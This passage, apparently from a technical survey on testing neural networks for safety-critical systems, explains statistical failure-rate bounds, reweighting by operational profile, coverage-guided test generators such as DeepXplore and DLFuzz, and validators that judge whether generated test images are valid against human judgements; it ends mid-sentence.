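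A test set can cover the full range of operating conditions without matching how often each one occurs. One with equal numbers of day and night photographs covers both, but it doesn't represent a fleet that drives 90% of its time by day. EASA's data objectives and the ISO/IEC draft set no numerical limit on this mismatch. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on turning assumptions about a system's operation into evidence about its network. A developer who reports "representative data" should therefore also report how often each condition is expected to occur in operation and how the test set compares.

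### The bound from tests without a failure

Once the tester has named a distribution *P* and can draw inputs from it, the failure rate follows from simple probability. Let θ be the network's true failure rate under *P*. Each test passes with probability 1 − θ. If the tests are independent, the probability that all *n* of them pass is

(1 − θ)^*n*

A high θ makes a run of passes unlikely. The 95% upper bound is the value of θ at which the probability of *n* passes falls to exactly 5%:

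(1 − θ)^*n* = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For small θ, ln(1 − θ) is close to −θ, and ln 0.05 is about −3.0, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*. If 10,000 tests produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 3 × 10^-4.

The 95% means that if the true failure rate were above the bound, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. The probability that the rate is below the bound also depends on how plausible different rates were before the test, so it may not be 95%.

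Failures raise the bound, but it remains useful. With one failure it is about 4.7/*n*, and with two about 6.3/*n*. A digit classifier that gets 20 of MNIST's 10,000 test images wrong has a measured failure rate of 0.2% and an upper bound of about 0.29%. The tester can also count only the failures that matter for safety. If a network makes many harmless errors but no harmful ones in 10,000 tests, the upper bound on its rate of harmful errors is 3 × 10^-4.

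A measured failure rate is easy to misread when the number of tests isn't reported. Under one procedure in the ISO/IEC draft, a system counts as robust if its measured failure rate is below the threshold. A network that passes all of its 20 tests has a measured rate of zero and so meets any threshold, but the upper bound on its failure rate is about 14%.

An overall bound can also hide weak evidence about rare conditions. Suppose the sign reader passes 10,000 tests in proportion to its operational profile.

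| Condition | Share of use | Tests, all passed | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day | 70% | 7,000 | 0.04% |
| Wet day | 20% | 2,000 | 0.15% |
| Dry night | 7% | 700 | 0.43% |
| Wet night | 3% | 300 | 1.0% |
| All use | 100% | 10,000 | 0.03% |

The overall figure is correct for the fleet as a whole. A driver who works only on wet nights has evidence for a limit of 1%, more than 30 times higher. (Each row has its own 95% confidence, so the chance that at least one of the bounds is wrong is greater than 5%.)

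### Failure rates near one in a billion

Aviation rules generally require that a catastrophic failure have an average probability of no more than about 10^-9 per flight hour. By the same formula, with hours in place of inputs, showing this by testing would take about 3 × 10^9 hours without a failure, or roughly 340,000 years. A thousand copies running in parallel would need about 340 years.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli, then at NASA, made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They also considered ways around it, such as running several separately written programs and taking a majority vote of their outputs. If each of three programs fails with probability 10^-5 and the failures are independent, two or more fail together with probability about 3 × 10^-10. But to rely on that number, engineers have to know that the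 failures are independent, and they can check this only by measuring how often the programs fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system for the original rate.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson had already reported evidence against independence in 1986. They ran a million tests on 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification, and the programs failed together far more often than independence would predict. Networks trained on the same examples seem at least as likely to share their errors.

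Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They asked what a person should believe after watching a system run for *t* hours without a failure. Suppose the person starts with no preference among failure rates λ. The probability of *t* hours without a failure is e^(−λ*t*), so after seeing them the person's belief about λ has the density *t*e^(−λ*t*). The probability of surviving a further *s* hours is then

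∫ *t* e^(−λ*t*) e^(−λ*s*) dλ = *t* / (*t* + *s*)

When *s* = *t*, this probability is one half, so after 10,000 hours without a failure, the person should give even odds on another 10,000. The probability of a billion more hours without a failure is about one in 100,000. Someone who finishes the test confident in a failure rate of 10^-9 per hour must have strongly believed in it beforehand, and the test added very little to that confidence. Littlewood and Strigini considered other grounds for such a belief, including experience with similar products and the quality of the development process, and found none that could justify such a low rate.

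The limit is even tighter when the trial is a single input. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misread image caused an accident, a limit of 10^-9 accidents per hour would require a failure rate below 3 × 10^-14 per image. A network whose failure rate equals the bound of 3 × 10^-4 would misread about 11 images an hour. Engineers therefore have to design the rest of the system to tolerate wrong outputs and show that it does.

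The draft aviation standard from SAE International and EUROCAE avoids the problem by limiting its first issue to components graded C or below. Aviation engineers grade components from A to E by the worst effect a failure could have, where A is catastrophic and C is "major". The usual limit for a major system failure is 10^-5 per flight hour, although the grade doesn't assign a failure rate to the software itself. Demonstrating 10^-5 takes about 300,000 hours without a failure, which 100 copies could complete in four months.

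Cofer suggests that a network might be acceptable even at level A if it takes only a few numbers from sensors, each with a known minimum and maximum. Developers could then use mathematical proof, or cover the domain with extremely dense tests. Neither approach extrapolates from a sample the way the 3/*n* bound does. Cofer excludes networks that take images, because they can't yet meet the requirements.

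### Reweighting results by use

A test set often has the wrong proportions for a good reason. Testers may want plenty of night photographs because the network does badly on them, even if the vans rarely drive at night. They can correct for this if they keep the results for each condition separate. Let *p*ₖ be the share of use that falls in condition *k*, and *r*ₖ the failure rate in that condition. Then

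R(P) = Σ *p*ₖ *r*ₖ

Suppose the sign reader fails on 1% of day photographs and 5% of night photographs. On a test set with equal numbers of each, its failure rate is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 5% = 3%. For vans that take 90% of their photographs by day, the rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4%. For a night delivery service that takes 90% of its photographs at night, the rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 5% = 4.6%.

Keeping the conditions separate gives a much better answer than the general bounds that link two distributions. The total variation distance between the equal mix and the 90% daytime mix is 0.4, so that bound allows a failure rate of up to 43% in use. The largest density ratio is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, which gives a limit of 5.4%. Reweighting gives 1.4% because it uses the separate results instead of a worst-case assumption about where the failures are.

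The ratio of day to night tests also matters when there are no failures to reweight. If the network passes 5,000 day tests and 5,000 night tests, the data are compatible with a daytime failure rate of up to 3/5,000, or 0.06%. Daytime is 90% of use, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 0.06% = 0.054%. This is 1.8 times the 0.03% bound from 10,000 tests that are 90% day and 10% night.

The calculation assumes that the day photographs in the test set resemble those in use. If the test set has only clear noon skies and the vans start at dawn, the 1% may be wrong for the vans, and changing its weight won't correct it. An error in the shares is usually less serious. If daytime is really 80% of use, the failure rate is 1.8% instead of 1.4%.

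### Predicting a robot's failures in new conditions

O'Brien and colleagues used reweighting to define machine learning dependability, the probability that a network completes its task without causing harm under stated operating conditions. Any other outcome is either a task failure, which leaves the task undone but causes no harm, or a harmful failure, which breaks a safety constraint whether or not the network finishes the task. The probabilities of the three outcomes add up to one.

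To predict how often each outcome will occur in operation, the tester divides the possible scenarios into regions and measures how often each outcome occurs in each region. The tester then averages these rates, weighting each region by its probability in operation. The method requires at least one test in every region.

O'Brien and colleagues tried this approach on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal up to 50 inches away without hitting a moving obstacle. A small network moved the robot five inches forwards or backwards each second for 100 seconds. Three quantities defined a scenario: the obstacle's speed (0 to 10 inches per second), its starting time (0 to 10 seconds) and the distance to the goal. They drew 100,000 scenarios uniformly from these ranges. The network succeeded in 90.35% of them, failed the task in 4.18% and caused collisions in 5.47%.

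Uniform sampling was reasonable here because every combination of the three quantities, unlike a random grid of pixels, is a meaningful scenario.

The failures clustered in two areas. The network had learned to wait for the obstacle to pass, so it ran out of time when the obstacle moved at 0.8 inches per second or less. All the collisions happened when the goal was at least 38.47 inches away. O'Brien and colleagues split each quantity into ten equal ranges, giving 1,000 regions with about 100 tests in each, and used these regions to predict results under four new sets of conditions.

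One set kept the speeds and starting times but placed every goal between 30 and 50 inches away. About 40% of the original tests had goals in that range, and all the collisions were among them, so the predicted collision rate is 5.47%/0.4, or about 13.7%. Two other sets concentrated the obstacle's speed around 3 inches per second on a bell curve, and one of these also concentrated the goal distance around 35 inches in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues ran 100,000 new simulations for each set. Every predicted rate was within 2 percentage points of the observed one. The predictions were less accurate for the bell curves, as expected, because a single average for a region ignores variation within it.

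An error of 2 percentage points is small for a success rate near 90% but far too large for a claim that collisions occur in fewer than one run in a thousand. O'Brien and colleagues leave confidence intervals to future work. If 100 tests in a region produce no collisions, the upper bound on the collision rate there is still about 3%.

Because of the test results, O'Brien and colleagues also added a rule that capped any goal passed to the network at 37.97 inches. The robot could still reach the original goal because it kept moving after reaching the reduced one. In 100,000 new test scenarios, harmful failures fell from 5.47% to 0.007% and success rose to 95.19%. The seven collisions in these tests give an upper bound of about 0.013% on the harmful failure rate.

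Applying the method to a camera is much harder. O'Brien and colleagues assume that the tester knows both distributions and that the recorded quantities include everything that affects the outcome. Three numbers described the robot's world almost completely, but two photographs of "a tree in the rain" can differ in countless ways. The number of regions also grows quickly. Ten quantities with ten ranges each make 10^10 regions, and each needs a test. In practice, testers can record only a few quantities and have to accept that the failure rate will vary within each region because of others they left out.

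### Assumptions that break the calculation

The 3/*n* bound assumes independent tests, and images from video are far from independent. Suppose the 10,000 photographs come from 100 drives, with 100 photographs each. If the network reads either all the signs on a drive correctly or none of them, there are effectively only 100 tests, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.03%. Correlation is usually weaker than that. A standard approximation from survey sampling divides the number of tests by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. With *m* = 100 and ρ = 0.1, the 10,000 photographs count as about 920 independent ones, and the bound is roughly 0.33%. The same problem arises if photographs from one drive end up in both the training set and the test set, which makes the test easier than actual use. The ISO/IEC draft recommends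 that the content of the test set be independent of the training set in meaning, which is stricter than excluding identical files.

Reusing a test set weakens the result because the developer can select a lucky network. If 20 candidate networks all have a true failure rate of 3 × 10^-4 and each is tested on its own 10,000 inputs, each has a 5% chance of passing every test. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. If the developer reports only that network, the claim that its failure rate is below 3 × 10^-4 deserves much less than 95% confidence. Allowing for 20 candidates chosen in advance doubles the bound from 3/*n* to about 6/*n*. There is no such simple correction if the developer looks at the failures, retrains the network to fix them and tests again on the same inputs. For this reason, EASA's guidance calls for separate datasets for training, choosing between versions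 and final testing. O'Brien and colleagues likewise drew new scenarios after using the first 100,000 to design their safety rule.

Wrong labels can bias the measured failure rate in either direction. If one label in a thousand is wrong, a perfect network will appear to fail about ten times in 10,000 tests. People can recheck those ten quickly, but failures hidden by a wrong label are much harder to find. If the same people labelled the training and test sets and always mistook one kind of sign for another, the network has probably learned their mistake and will pass. When the oracle misses half of all failures, a run with no observed failures supports a bound of only 6/*n*.

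The result also applies only to the network that the tester ran. Retraining produces a different function, even if the developer adds only a few examples. Converting the network to less precise numbers for a cheaper chip can also change the function. The ISO/IEC draft recommends using statistical tests to check that the results stay within the thresholds after such a conversion. Adding a detector that rejects some inputs also changes the failure rate, because the remaining inputs are a different population.

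A network's failure rate can change when it is used differently, even if the network stays the same. Some changes in use are easy to track without labels. If the vans' cameras record the time of each photograph and the share taken at night rises from 10% to 30%, the developer can immediately update the estimate from 1.4% to 2.2%. If a road sign is redesigned, none of the old results apply to it, and someone has to photograph and label new examples.

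## Deciding which generated tests are valid

The bounds on a failure rate require tests drawn from a specified distribution. Test generators usually start instead from images with known labels, called seeds, and search for changes that make the network give a wrong output. Because the search selects inputs on which the network fails, a tester can't use the share of failures to estimate a failure rate. The failures can still help a developer find weaknesses, but only if the altered images are valid. A generator can produce thousands of images that nobody has looked at.

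### Three generators that search for errors

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *DeepXplore*, proposed neuron coverage as a measure of how thoroughly a set of tests exercises a network. A neuron is one of the network's units, and it counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold *t*. For a set of tests *T* and a network with a set of neurons *M*, neuron coverage is

NC(T) = |{ *n* in M : out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in T }| / |M|

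Neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that its tests activate, is based on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that its tests execute. Code coverage is no use for networks because nearly the same code runs for every input. In each network that Pei and colleagues examined, ten random inputs executed every line but activated less than 34% of the neurons. Even the full MNIST test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three small digit classifiers from the LeNet family.

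Pei and colleagues took inactive neurons as a sign of untested behaviour, and supported this by showing that neurons respond differently to different digits. On average, an image activated about 84 of the 268 neurons in one classifier. Two images of the same digit shared about 74 active neurons, compared with about 46 for two images of different digits. This shows that activations carry information about the class, but not that a test which activates a new neuron is more likely to reveal a fault.

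DeepXplore, their generator, needs several networks for the same task and a seed to which they all give the same label *c*. It picks one network *j* and one inactive neuron *n*, then changes the image to increase

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*)

where the sum runs over all the networks except *j*, *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the score that network *k* gives to label *c*, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the output of neuron *n*. The first term keeps the other networks on the original label, the second pushes network *j* away from it, and the third raises coverage. DeepXplore calculates how each pixel affects the total, moves the pixels a small step in the direction that increases it, and repeats until the networks disagree. The calculation is much like the one in training, except that the pixels change and the parameters stay fixed.

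The user also chooses a kind of change. "Lighting" makes every pixel brighter or darker by the same amount, "occlusion" changes only a small rectangle, and "blackout" darkens many tiny patches to imitate dirt on a lens. These rules keep each change physically plausible, but they don't limit the total change. Riccio and Tonella found that the lighting change turned some digits almost completely white or black.

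*DLFuzz* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) removed the need for a second network. It changes an image to lower the score of the original label, raise the scores of the labels ranked just below it, and increase the outputs of a few selected neurons. If the label changes, DLFuzz reports an error, on the assumption that the image still shows the same thing. To make that assumption safer, it keeps the changes very small, on average about 90% smaller than DeepXplore's. Guo, Jiang and colleagues looked at all 366 images from their experiments and found none that had changed identity.

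*Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2018) presents a tool called DeepConcolic. "Concolic" combines "concrete", meaning that a program is run on actual inputs, and "symbolic", meaning that the input is treated as an unknown to be solved for. DeepConcolic first runs its existing tests and finds an inactive neuron that one of them nearly activated. It then solves for a new input that activates that neuron. A ReLU network is linear as long as none of its units switches on or off, so DeepConcolic can use linear constraints to require that the units in earlier layers stay on or off as they were and that the chosen neuron switches on. A solver then looks for the input nearest to the original test that satisfies these constraints. DeepConcolic can also use other kinds of optimisation. Once the tests are generated, a separate oracle searches them for pairs of nearby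 inputs with different labels.

Guo and colleagues, in their survey of coverage-guided testing, consider concolic testing limited because it optimises the activation of individual neurons, which gives a shallow picture of what a network does. The same objection applies to the coverage terms in DeepXplore and DLFuzz. None of the three objectives rewards an image for looking like a digit.

### How DAIV sets its threshold

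Dola and colleagues measured how many of these generated tests resemble the training data. Their validator, which later papers call Distribution-Aware Input Validation (DAIV), uses a VAE trained on the same images as the network under test. The decoder returns a mean μ and a spread σ for every pixel. DAIV encodes an image *x*, draws *L* codes from the resulting distribution, decodes each one, and calculates how probable the original image is under the decoded values:

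*r*(*x*) = (1/*L*) Σ *p*(*x* | μₗ, σₗ)

This average is the reconstruction probability. It should be high for images like the training data and low for others, but it has no natural cut-off between valid and invalid.

To set one, DAIV needs an anomaly dataset, a collection of images of the same size that show different things. For MNIST, Dola and colleagues used Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothing. Their other digit dataset was Street View House Numbers (SVHN), colour photographs of digits on house number plates, and for that they used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They calculated *r*(*x*) for the digits and the anomalies, tried many thresholds, and kept the one with the highest F-measure:

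F = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If valid images count as positives, the precision *P* is the share of accepted images that are valid, and the recall *R* is the share of valid images that DAIV accepts. The best thresholds gave F-measures of 0.99 for MNIST and 0.94 for SVHN. DAIV can therefore distinguish digits from clothing almost perfectly, but its thresholds were not fitted to generated tests, which are altered digits.

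### The 42% figure

Dola and colleagues tested eight networks, four trained on MNIST and four on SVHN, with between 52 and 28,884 neurons and accuracies of 94.7% to 99.1%. They gave DeepXplore and DLFuzz 500 seeds from each dataset. They gave DeepConcolic a single seed and a 12-hour limit, as in its developers' experiments. On average, DAIV classified 42% of the generated tests as invalid.

The rates behind this average range from less than 1% to 100%. DAIV rejected every DeepConcolic test for the eight networks. For the MNIST networks, it rejected more than 90% of DeepXplore's occlusion tests and less than 1% of its blackout tests. With the lighting change, it rejected 94% and 63% of the tests for two of the MNIST networks and less than 1% for the other two. It rejected 36% to 46% of DLFuzz's tests for three MNIST networks, less than 1% for the fourth, and 9% to 20% for the SVHN networks.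 Different generators or settings could easily have produced an average of 20% or 70%.

The choice of statistical model matters just as much, because two models can separate ordinary digits from clothing equally well, yet one can reject slightly altered digits that the other accepts. Dola and colleagues repeated the check with PixelCNN++, a model that predicts each pixel from the ones before it and so gives an explicit probability for the whole image. PixelCNN++ separated MNIST from Fashion-MNIST as well as the VAE did, with an F-measure of 0.99. It also rejected every DeepConcolic test. But it rejected all of DLFuzz's MNIST tests, whereas the VAE had accepted nearly all of those for the fourth network.

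### Coverage from invalid tests

A network has no separate code for invalid inputs, so they count towards the same coverage score as valid ones. Dola and colleagues illustrate this with a LeNet classifier that has 52 neurons. The first 100 valid DeepXplore tests activated 36 of them, a coverage of 0.692. The first 100 invalid tests activated 35, including six that the valid tests had not. Together the two sets activated 42 neurons, a coverage of 0.808. A tester who relied on coverage would conclude that the invalid tests had made the test set much more thorough.

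With DLFuzz, the first 100 valid tests activated 24 neurons of the same network, and the first 100 invalid tests activated 23 of the same 24. The invalid tests therefore added no coverage, but on their own they scored almost as high as the valid ones.

Dola and colleagues compared the coverage of valid and invalid tests across eight networks, three test generators and four coverage measures. Besides neuron coverage, they used three measures based on the range of outputs each neuron produces on the training data. One divides this range into 100 parts and counts how many the tests reach. The other two count outputs outside the range, one at both ends and the other only at the top. In 72% of the comparisons, the invalid tests matched or exceeded the coverage of the valid ones.

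This percentage somewhat overstates the result. DeepConcolic had no valid tests, so its 32 of the 96 comparisons automatically favour the invalid tests. In the published figures for the other two generators, invalid tests matched or exceeded valid ones in 38 of 64 comparisons (59%), including five ties at zero. The two sets also often differed in size, and adding tests can raise coverage but never lower it. The main point still holds, because a measure that favours valid tests should not produce a nearly even split. Measures that count outputs beyond the training range may even favour unusual inputs by design.

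Riccio and Tonella cite work in which higher neuron coverage did not necessarily reveal more errors and sometimes led to less natural inputs. Measuring coverage therefore can't replace checking the tests themselves.

### Other automated validators

SelfOracle, originally a tool for detecting unusual conditions in self-driving cars, also uses a VAE but doesn't need an anomaly dataset. Its decoder returns a single image, and the reconstruction error *e* measures how far that image is from the original. SelfOracle calculates this error for the training images and fits a Gamma distribution to the results. This is a flexible curve for positive quantities, with a peak and a long tail to the right. The tester then chooses a false-alarm rate α, and SelfOracle sets its threshold τ so that

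Pr(*e* > τ) = α

under the fitted curve. With α = 0.01%, the value that Riccio and Tonella used, the validator should reject about one in 10,000 ordinary images. The tester controls how many ordinary images SelfOracle rejects but has no corresponding control over how many invalid images it accepts. A smaller α gives a higher threshold, so more of both kinds get through.

Distance-based validators compare images by their features, the list of numbers a neural network produces for each image, instead of rebuilding their pixels. Images with similar content should have similar features. DeepKNN measures the distance from a test image to its *k*-th nearest training image. Zhang, Keung and colleagues, in *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, set the DeepKNN threshold so that it accepted 95% of valid test images, with *k* = 50 for MNIST. DeepSVDD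 trains the network to map the training images into a small sphere and rejects any image outside it.

A multimodal language model, which processes both text and images, can also check whether generated images are valid. Maryam and colleagues gave such models a description of what counts as valid for each dataset and asked for a yes-or-no decision on each image. They didn't include example images because, in preliminary experiments, the models tended to repeat the examples' labels regardless of what the new image showed.

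### Comparison with human judgement

Riccio and Tonella recruited 220 participants for their study through the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk. They used five test generators: DeepXplore, DLFuzz, and the newer Sinvad, Feature Perturbations and DeepJanus. Sinvad changes images by altering the latent code of a generative model, while Feature Perturbations alters the output of a generative model's early layers. DeepJanus converts a digit into a set of curves, moves their control points and redraws the digit.

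Each generator produced 100 tests for MNIST and 100 for SVHN, all from seeds that showed a 5. For ImageNet, every generator except DeepJanus produced 20 tests from pictures of pizza. Two people looked at each image and either chose a class or said that the image didn't belong to the task. Riccio and Tonella discarded images if the two people disagreed on validity. This removed at most 7% of any generator's MNIST tests but 24% to 32% of its SVHN tests, so the SVHN results cover the images that are easier to judge.

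The table gives their results for the digits. The last column is the share of valid tests that people still labelled as a 5.

| Dataset | Generator | DAIV accepted | SelfOracle accepted | People accepted | Kept their label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepXplore | 35% | 35% | 81% | 92% |
| MNIST | DLFuzz | 37% | 85% | 100% | 99% |
| MNIST | Sinvad | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| MNIST | Feature Perturbations | 90% | 100% | 99% | 54% |
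| MNIST | DeepJanus | 97% | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| SVHN | DeepXplore | 51% | 99% | 77% | 79% |
| SVHN | DLFuzz | 100% | 100% | 96% | 50% |
| SVHN | Sinvad | 100% | 100% | 90% | 9% |
| SVHN | Feature Perturbations | 99% | 100% | 81% | 46% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 0% | 1% | 61% | 9% |

The validators' average agreement with people, 78%, is a poor result when most tests are valid, although Riccio and Tonella call it a good match. By their counts, a validator that accepted every test would have agreed with people on about 96% of the MNIST tests, 81% of the SVHN tests and 88% of the ImageNet tests, an average of 88%.

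Both validators did especially badly on MNIST. People agreed that 19 of the tests were invalid, 18 of them from DeepXplore, and both validators accepted all 19. Among the tests people agreed about, DAIV rejected 138 and SelfOracle rejected 60, and people considered all of these valid. One likely reason is that a nearly blank image is easy for a VAE to rebuild, while a readable digit on a speckled background is hard.

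DAIV did better on SVHN, where it rejected 40 of the 70 invalid tests. But it also rejected 78 valid ones, including all 46 valid tests from DeepJanus. DeepJanus had turned colour photographs into black-and-white digits, which look nothing like the training data but are often still readable.

Zhang and colleagues found similar problems in a smaller study of an MNIST digit classifier and a network that predicts steering angles from dashboard photographs. They used 100 seeds, four volunteers and three generators: DeepXplore (with each of its three kinds of change), DLFuzz and Sinvad. For the digits, the average accuracy was 49% for PixelCNN++, 51% for DAIV, 69% for DeepSVDD and 72% for DeepKNN. People accepted 84% of the digit tests, so accepting everything would again have been more accurate than any of these four methods. For the driving photographs, DeepSVDD was the most accurate at 77%,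 just above the 75% from accepting everything. Sinvad's driving images were so blurred that people rejected all 100, but DAIV and DeepSVDD accepted every one.

### What the human study changes

The 42% figure is the average share of tests to which one statistical model, with one threshold, gave a low probability, which can differ widely from the share that people find meaningless. On MNIST, DAIV would classify 65% of DeepXplore's tests as invalid, compared with 19% when people judged them, and 63% of DLFuzz's tests, compared with none. The human result for DLFuzz is also consistent with its developers' own inspection of 366 images.

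The human study can't be used to correct the 42% figure, because Riccio and Tonella used only one kind of seed per dataset, changed DeepXplore to test a single network, and left out DeepConcolic, the generator with the highest rate of rejected tests. DAIV can also underestimate the number of invalid tests. It accepted all of DLFuzz's SVHN tests, but people rejected 4% of them.

A tester who defines validity by the training distribution could still exclude readable digits on grey backgrounds, but would need a reliable way to measure that distribution. Many of the same tests were valid under the VAE and invalid under PixelCNN++, or the reverse. The finding about coverage depends less on whether the rejected tests are invalid or just unusual, because neuron coverage mostly failed to distinguish them from the tests that DAIV accepted.

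### Valid images that changed class

Most generators assume label preservation, meaning that their changes never alter the correct label. When this assumption fails, a valid image can produce a false error report. Suppose a generator starts with an image of a 5 and closes the lower loop until it shows a 6. If the network correctly labels the new image a 6, the generator still reports an error because the seed's label was 5.

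In Riccio and Tonella's study, only 38% of valid SVHN tests kept their label, averaged over the five generators. Sinvad and DeepJanus did worst, at 9% each. If Sinvad reports 1,000 errors on SVHN, about 900 of the images should be valid, but only about 80 of those would be real errors. Both VAE-based validators accept all of Sinvad's images because they look like house numbers, and a convincing 6 resembles the training data as closely as a convincing 5.

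A generator can therefore look good or bad depending on which check the tester applies. On SVHN, people accepted 90% of Sinvad's tests as valid and 77% of DeepXplore's. But about 61% of DeepXplore's tests were valid and still showed the seed's digit, a 5, compared with about 8% of Sinvad's. Generators that work inside a generative model can move a long way from the seed, which makes their images more varied but also more likely to change class.

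Making only small changes to the pixels does not reliably preserve the label either. DLFuzz kept the label in 99% of its valid MNIST tests but only 50% of its valid SVHN tests. Part of the difference may come from the SVHN photographs, which have low resolution and sometimes include parts of neighbouring digits. People may have misread some images that DLFuzz had barely altered.

DeepXplore originally used disagreement between networks as its oracle, which avoids part of the problem. If networks disagree on an image that clearly shows one digit, at least one of them is wrong, whatever digit the seed showed. Riccio and Tonella's modified DeepXplore lost this advantage because it compared a single network's output with the seed's label.

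### Why VAE validators accept almost everything on ImageNet

On ImageNet, DAIV and SelfOracle both accepted all the generated test images. They agreed with people 87% of the time, because people also accepted most of the images. For Sinvad's images, agreement was only 60%, and the two people who looked at each image disagreed about half the time.

ImageNet contains over a million photographs of 1,000 kinds of object, so a VAE trained on it learns to reconstruct almost any texture or edge, including those in an incoherent patchwork. The reconstruction error combines the errors at all the pixels and does not specifically measure whether the parts fit together.

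DAIV's threshold can also be hard to choose. Riccio and Tonella used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, as the anomaly dataset for ImageNet. It met the requirements because its images were the right size and belonged to different categories from ImageNet's. But portraits are photographs too, and the VAE reconstructed many of them about as well as ImageNet pictures, so no threshold separated the two sets well.

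In that situation, the F-measure itself favours accepting everything. Suppose the two datasets are equally large and their scores have exactly the same distribution. A threshold that accepts a share *a* of each has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of *a*, so

F = *a* / (*a* + 0.5)

This grows with *a* and reaches its maximum of 0.67 when the validator accepts every image. A tester who sets a threshold this way should therefore check the F-measure as well as the threshold. If the best F-measure on equal-sized sets is near 0.67, the validator does not usefully separate the two sets.

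SelfOracle doesn't depend on an anomaly dataset, but its threshold has to be high enough to accept nearly all of ImageNet's varied training images. So a patchwork of familiar textures can easily fall below the threshold and be accepted as valid.

### A validator trained on human judgements

Maryam and colleagues took a more direct approach with DeepNaqqal, a classifier that learns from people's decisions about whether generated tests are valid. They started with VGG16, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet. They replaced its last part with a new one that has two outputs, valid and invalid, and trained only the new part. The rest of VGG16 supplies features it learned from ordinary photographs. This technique, called transfer learning, needs far fewer examples than training a whole network.

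The examples came from Riccio and Tonella's study. Its 80 ImageNet images were too few, so Maryam and colleagues generated 480 new ones and had 96 more people judge them. They used 70% of the images for training and 30% for testing, with the same mix of generators and of valid and invalid images in both parts. Because invalid images were scarce, they added slightly cropped, rotated or recoloured copies of images from small groups. They kept a copy only if the network under test still misclassified it, so that the training examples still resembled the tests DeepNaqqal would have to judge.

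The table shows how often each validator agreed with people on the test images.

| Validator | MNIST | SVHN | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepNaqqal | 98.0% | 85.9% | 96.1% |
| DAIV | 67.7% | 70.1% | 94.7% |
| SelfOracle | 83.4% | 75.9% | 93.9% |
| DeepSVDD | 82.6% | 79.2% | 68.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 78.2% | 75.2% | 92.2% |
| GPT-4o | 77.7% | 68.2% | 89.6% |
| LLaVA | 66.7% | 61.0% | 86.7% |

DeepNaqqal was the most accurate on all three datasets. The language models did well on photographs but poorly on digits, and GPT-5.1 wrongly rejected about 74% of DLFuzz's MNIST tests. All three language models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

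DeepNaqqal's advantage over accepting every test is much smaller. Accepting every test would score about 96% on MNIST and 81% on SVHN, roughly two and five percentage points below DeepNaqqal. DeepNaqqal is still the only validator in the table that does better than this on both datasets.

Testers will often want to use a validator with a generator that didn't exist when the validator was trained. To imitate this, Maryam and colleagues trained DeepNaqqal on the tests from all but one generator and tested it on the other. Its average accuracy was 96.0% on MNIST, 81.9% on SVHN and 92.9% on ImageNet. Accepting every test would be about as accurate on MNIST and SVHN, and DAIV did slightly better on ImageNet, with 93.9%.

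These averages combine useful results for some generators with harmful ones for others. On SVHN, DeepNaqqal reached 73.7% on DeepJanus's tests and 86.8% on DeepXplore's, while accepting everything would give 61% and 76%. It evidently rejected many invalid images of a kind absent from its training data. But it reached only 84.9% on DLFuzz's tests and 82.6% on Sinvad's, where accepting everything would give 96% and 91%, so it must have rejected a fair number of valid tests. A tester with a new generator can't know in advance whether DeepNaqqal will do better or worse than accepting everything.

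The MNIST results are based on only 19 invalid examples from Riccio and Tonella's study, so a 30% test set would contain about six. If DeepXplore is the generator left out, only one invalid image remains for training, and all the other invalid training examples must be altered copies of it. DeepNaqqal still reached 84.3% on DeepXplore's tests, compared with 81% from accepting every test, but this is weak evidence about how it would handle other kinds of invalid image.

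All the digit seeds showed a 5 and all the ImageNet seeds showed pizza, so the results may not carry over to other classes. The training and test images also exclude any that two people disagreed on, and these are presumably the hardest to judge. But DeepNaqqal needs fairly few labels. With only a tenth of the training images, its accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on MNIST, 3.3 on SVHN and 2.8 on ImageNet, although a small fall is to be expected because accepting every image already gives such high accuracy.

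Accuracy alone is a poor way to compare validators. A tester needs to know both the share of invalid tests that a validator removes and the share of valid tests that it wrongly removes. On MNIST, DAIV had an accuracy of 67%, even though it removed none of the invalid tests and 30% of the valid ones.

DeepNaqqal also doesn't check label preservation, since its only outputs are valid and invalid. People can check both validity and label by choosing a class or rejecting the image, as they did in Riccio and Tonella's study. They can estimate how many reported errors are real by examining a random sample. Suppose a generator reports 10,000 errors and people examine 200 of them, chosen at random. If 90 of those images are valid, still show the original class and are misclassified by the network, then about 45% of the reports are real errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 38% to 52%.

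## Generating tests from a model of the data

A generator can use a model of the data while it searches for tests. The model may be a trained network, such as a VAE, or a description written by a programmer, such as a set of pen strokes for a digit. A validator that runs after the search can only discard bad tests, so the computing time spent on them is wasted.

### Adding the data model's probability to the objective

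DeepXplore's objective combines disagreement between networks with neuron coverage. Dola and colleagues added a term that rewards resemblance to the training data. If obj1 is DeepXplore's objective and obj2 is DAIV's reconstruction probability, the new objective is

obj = obj1 + λ · obj2

where λ sets the weight of the new term. For each seed, the generator works as follows:

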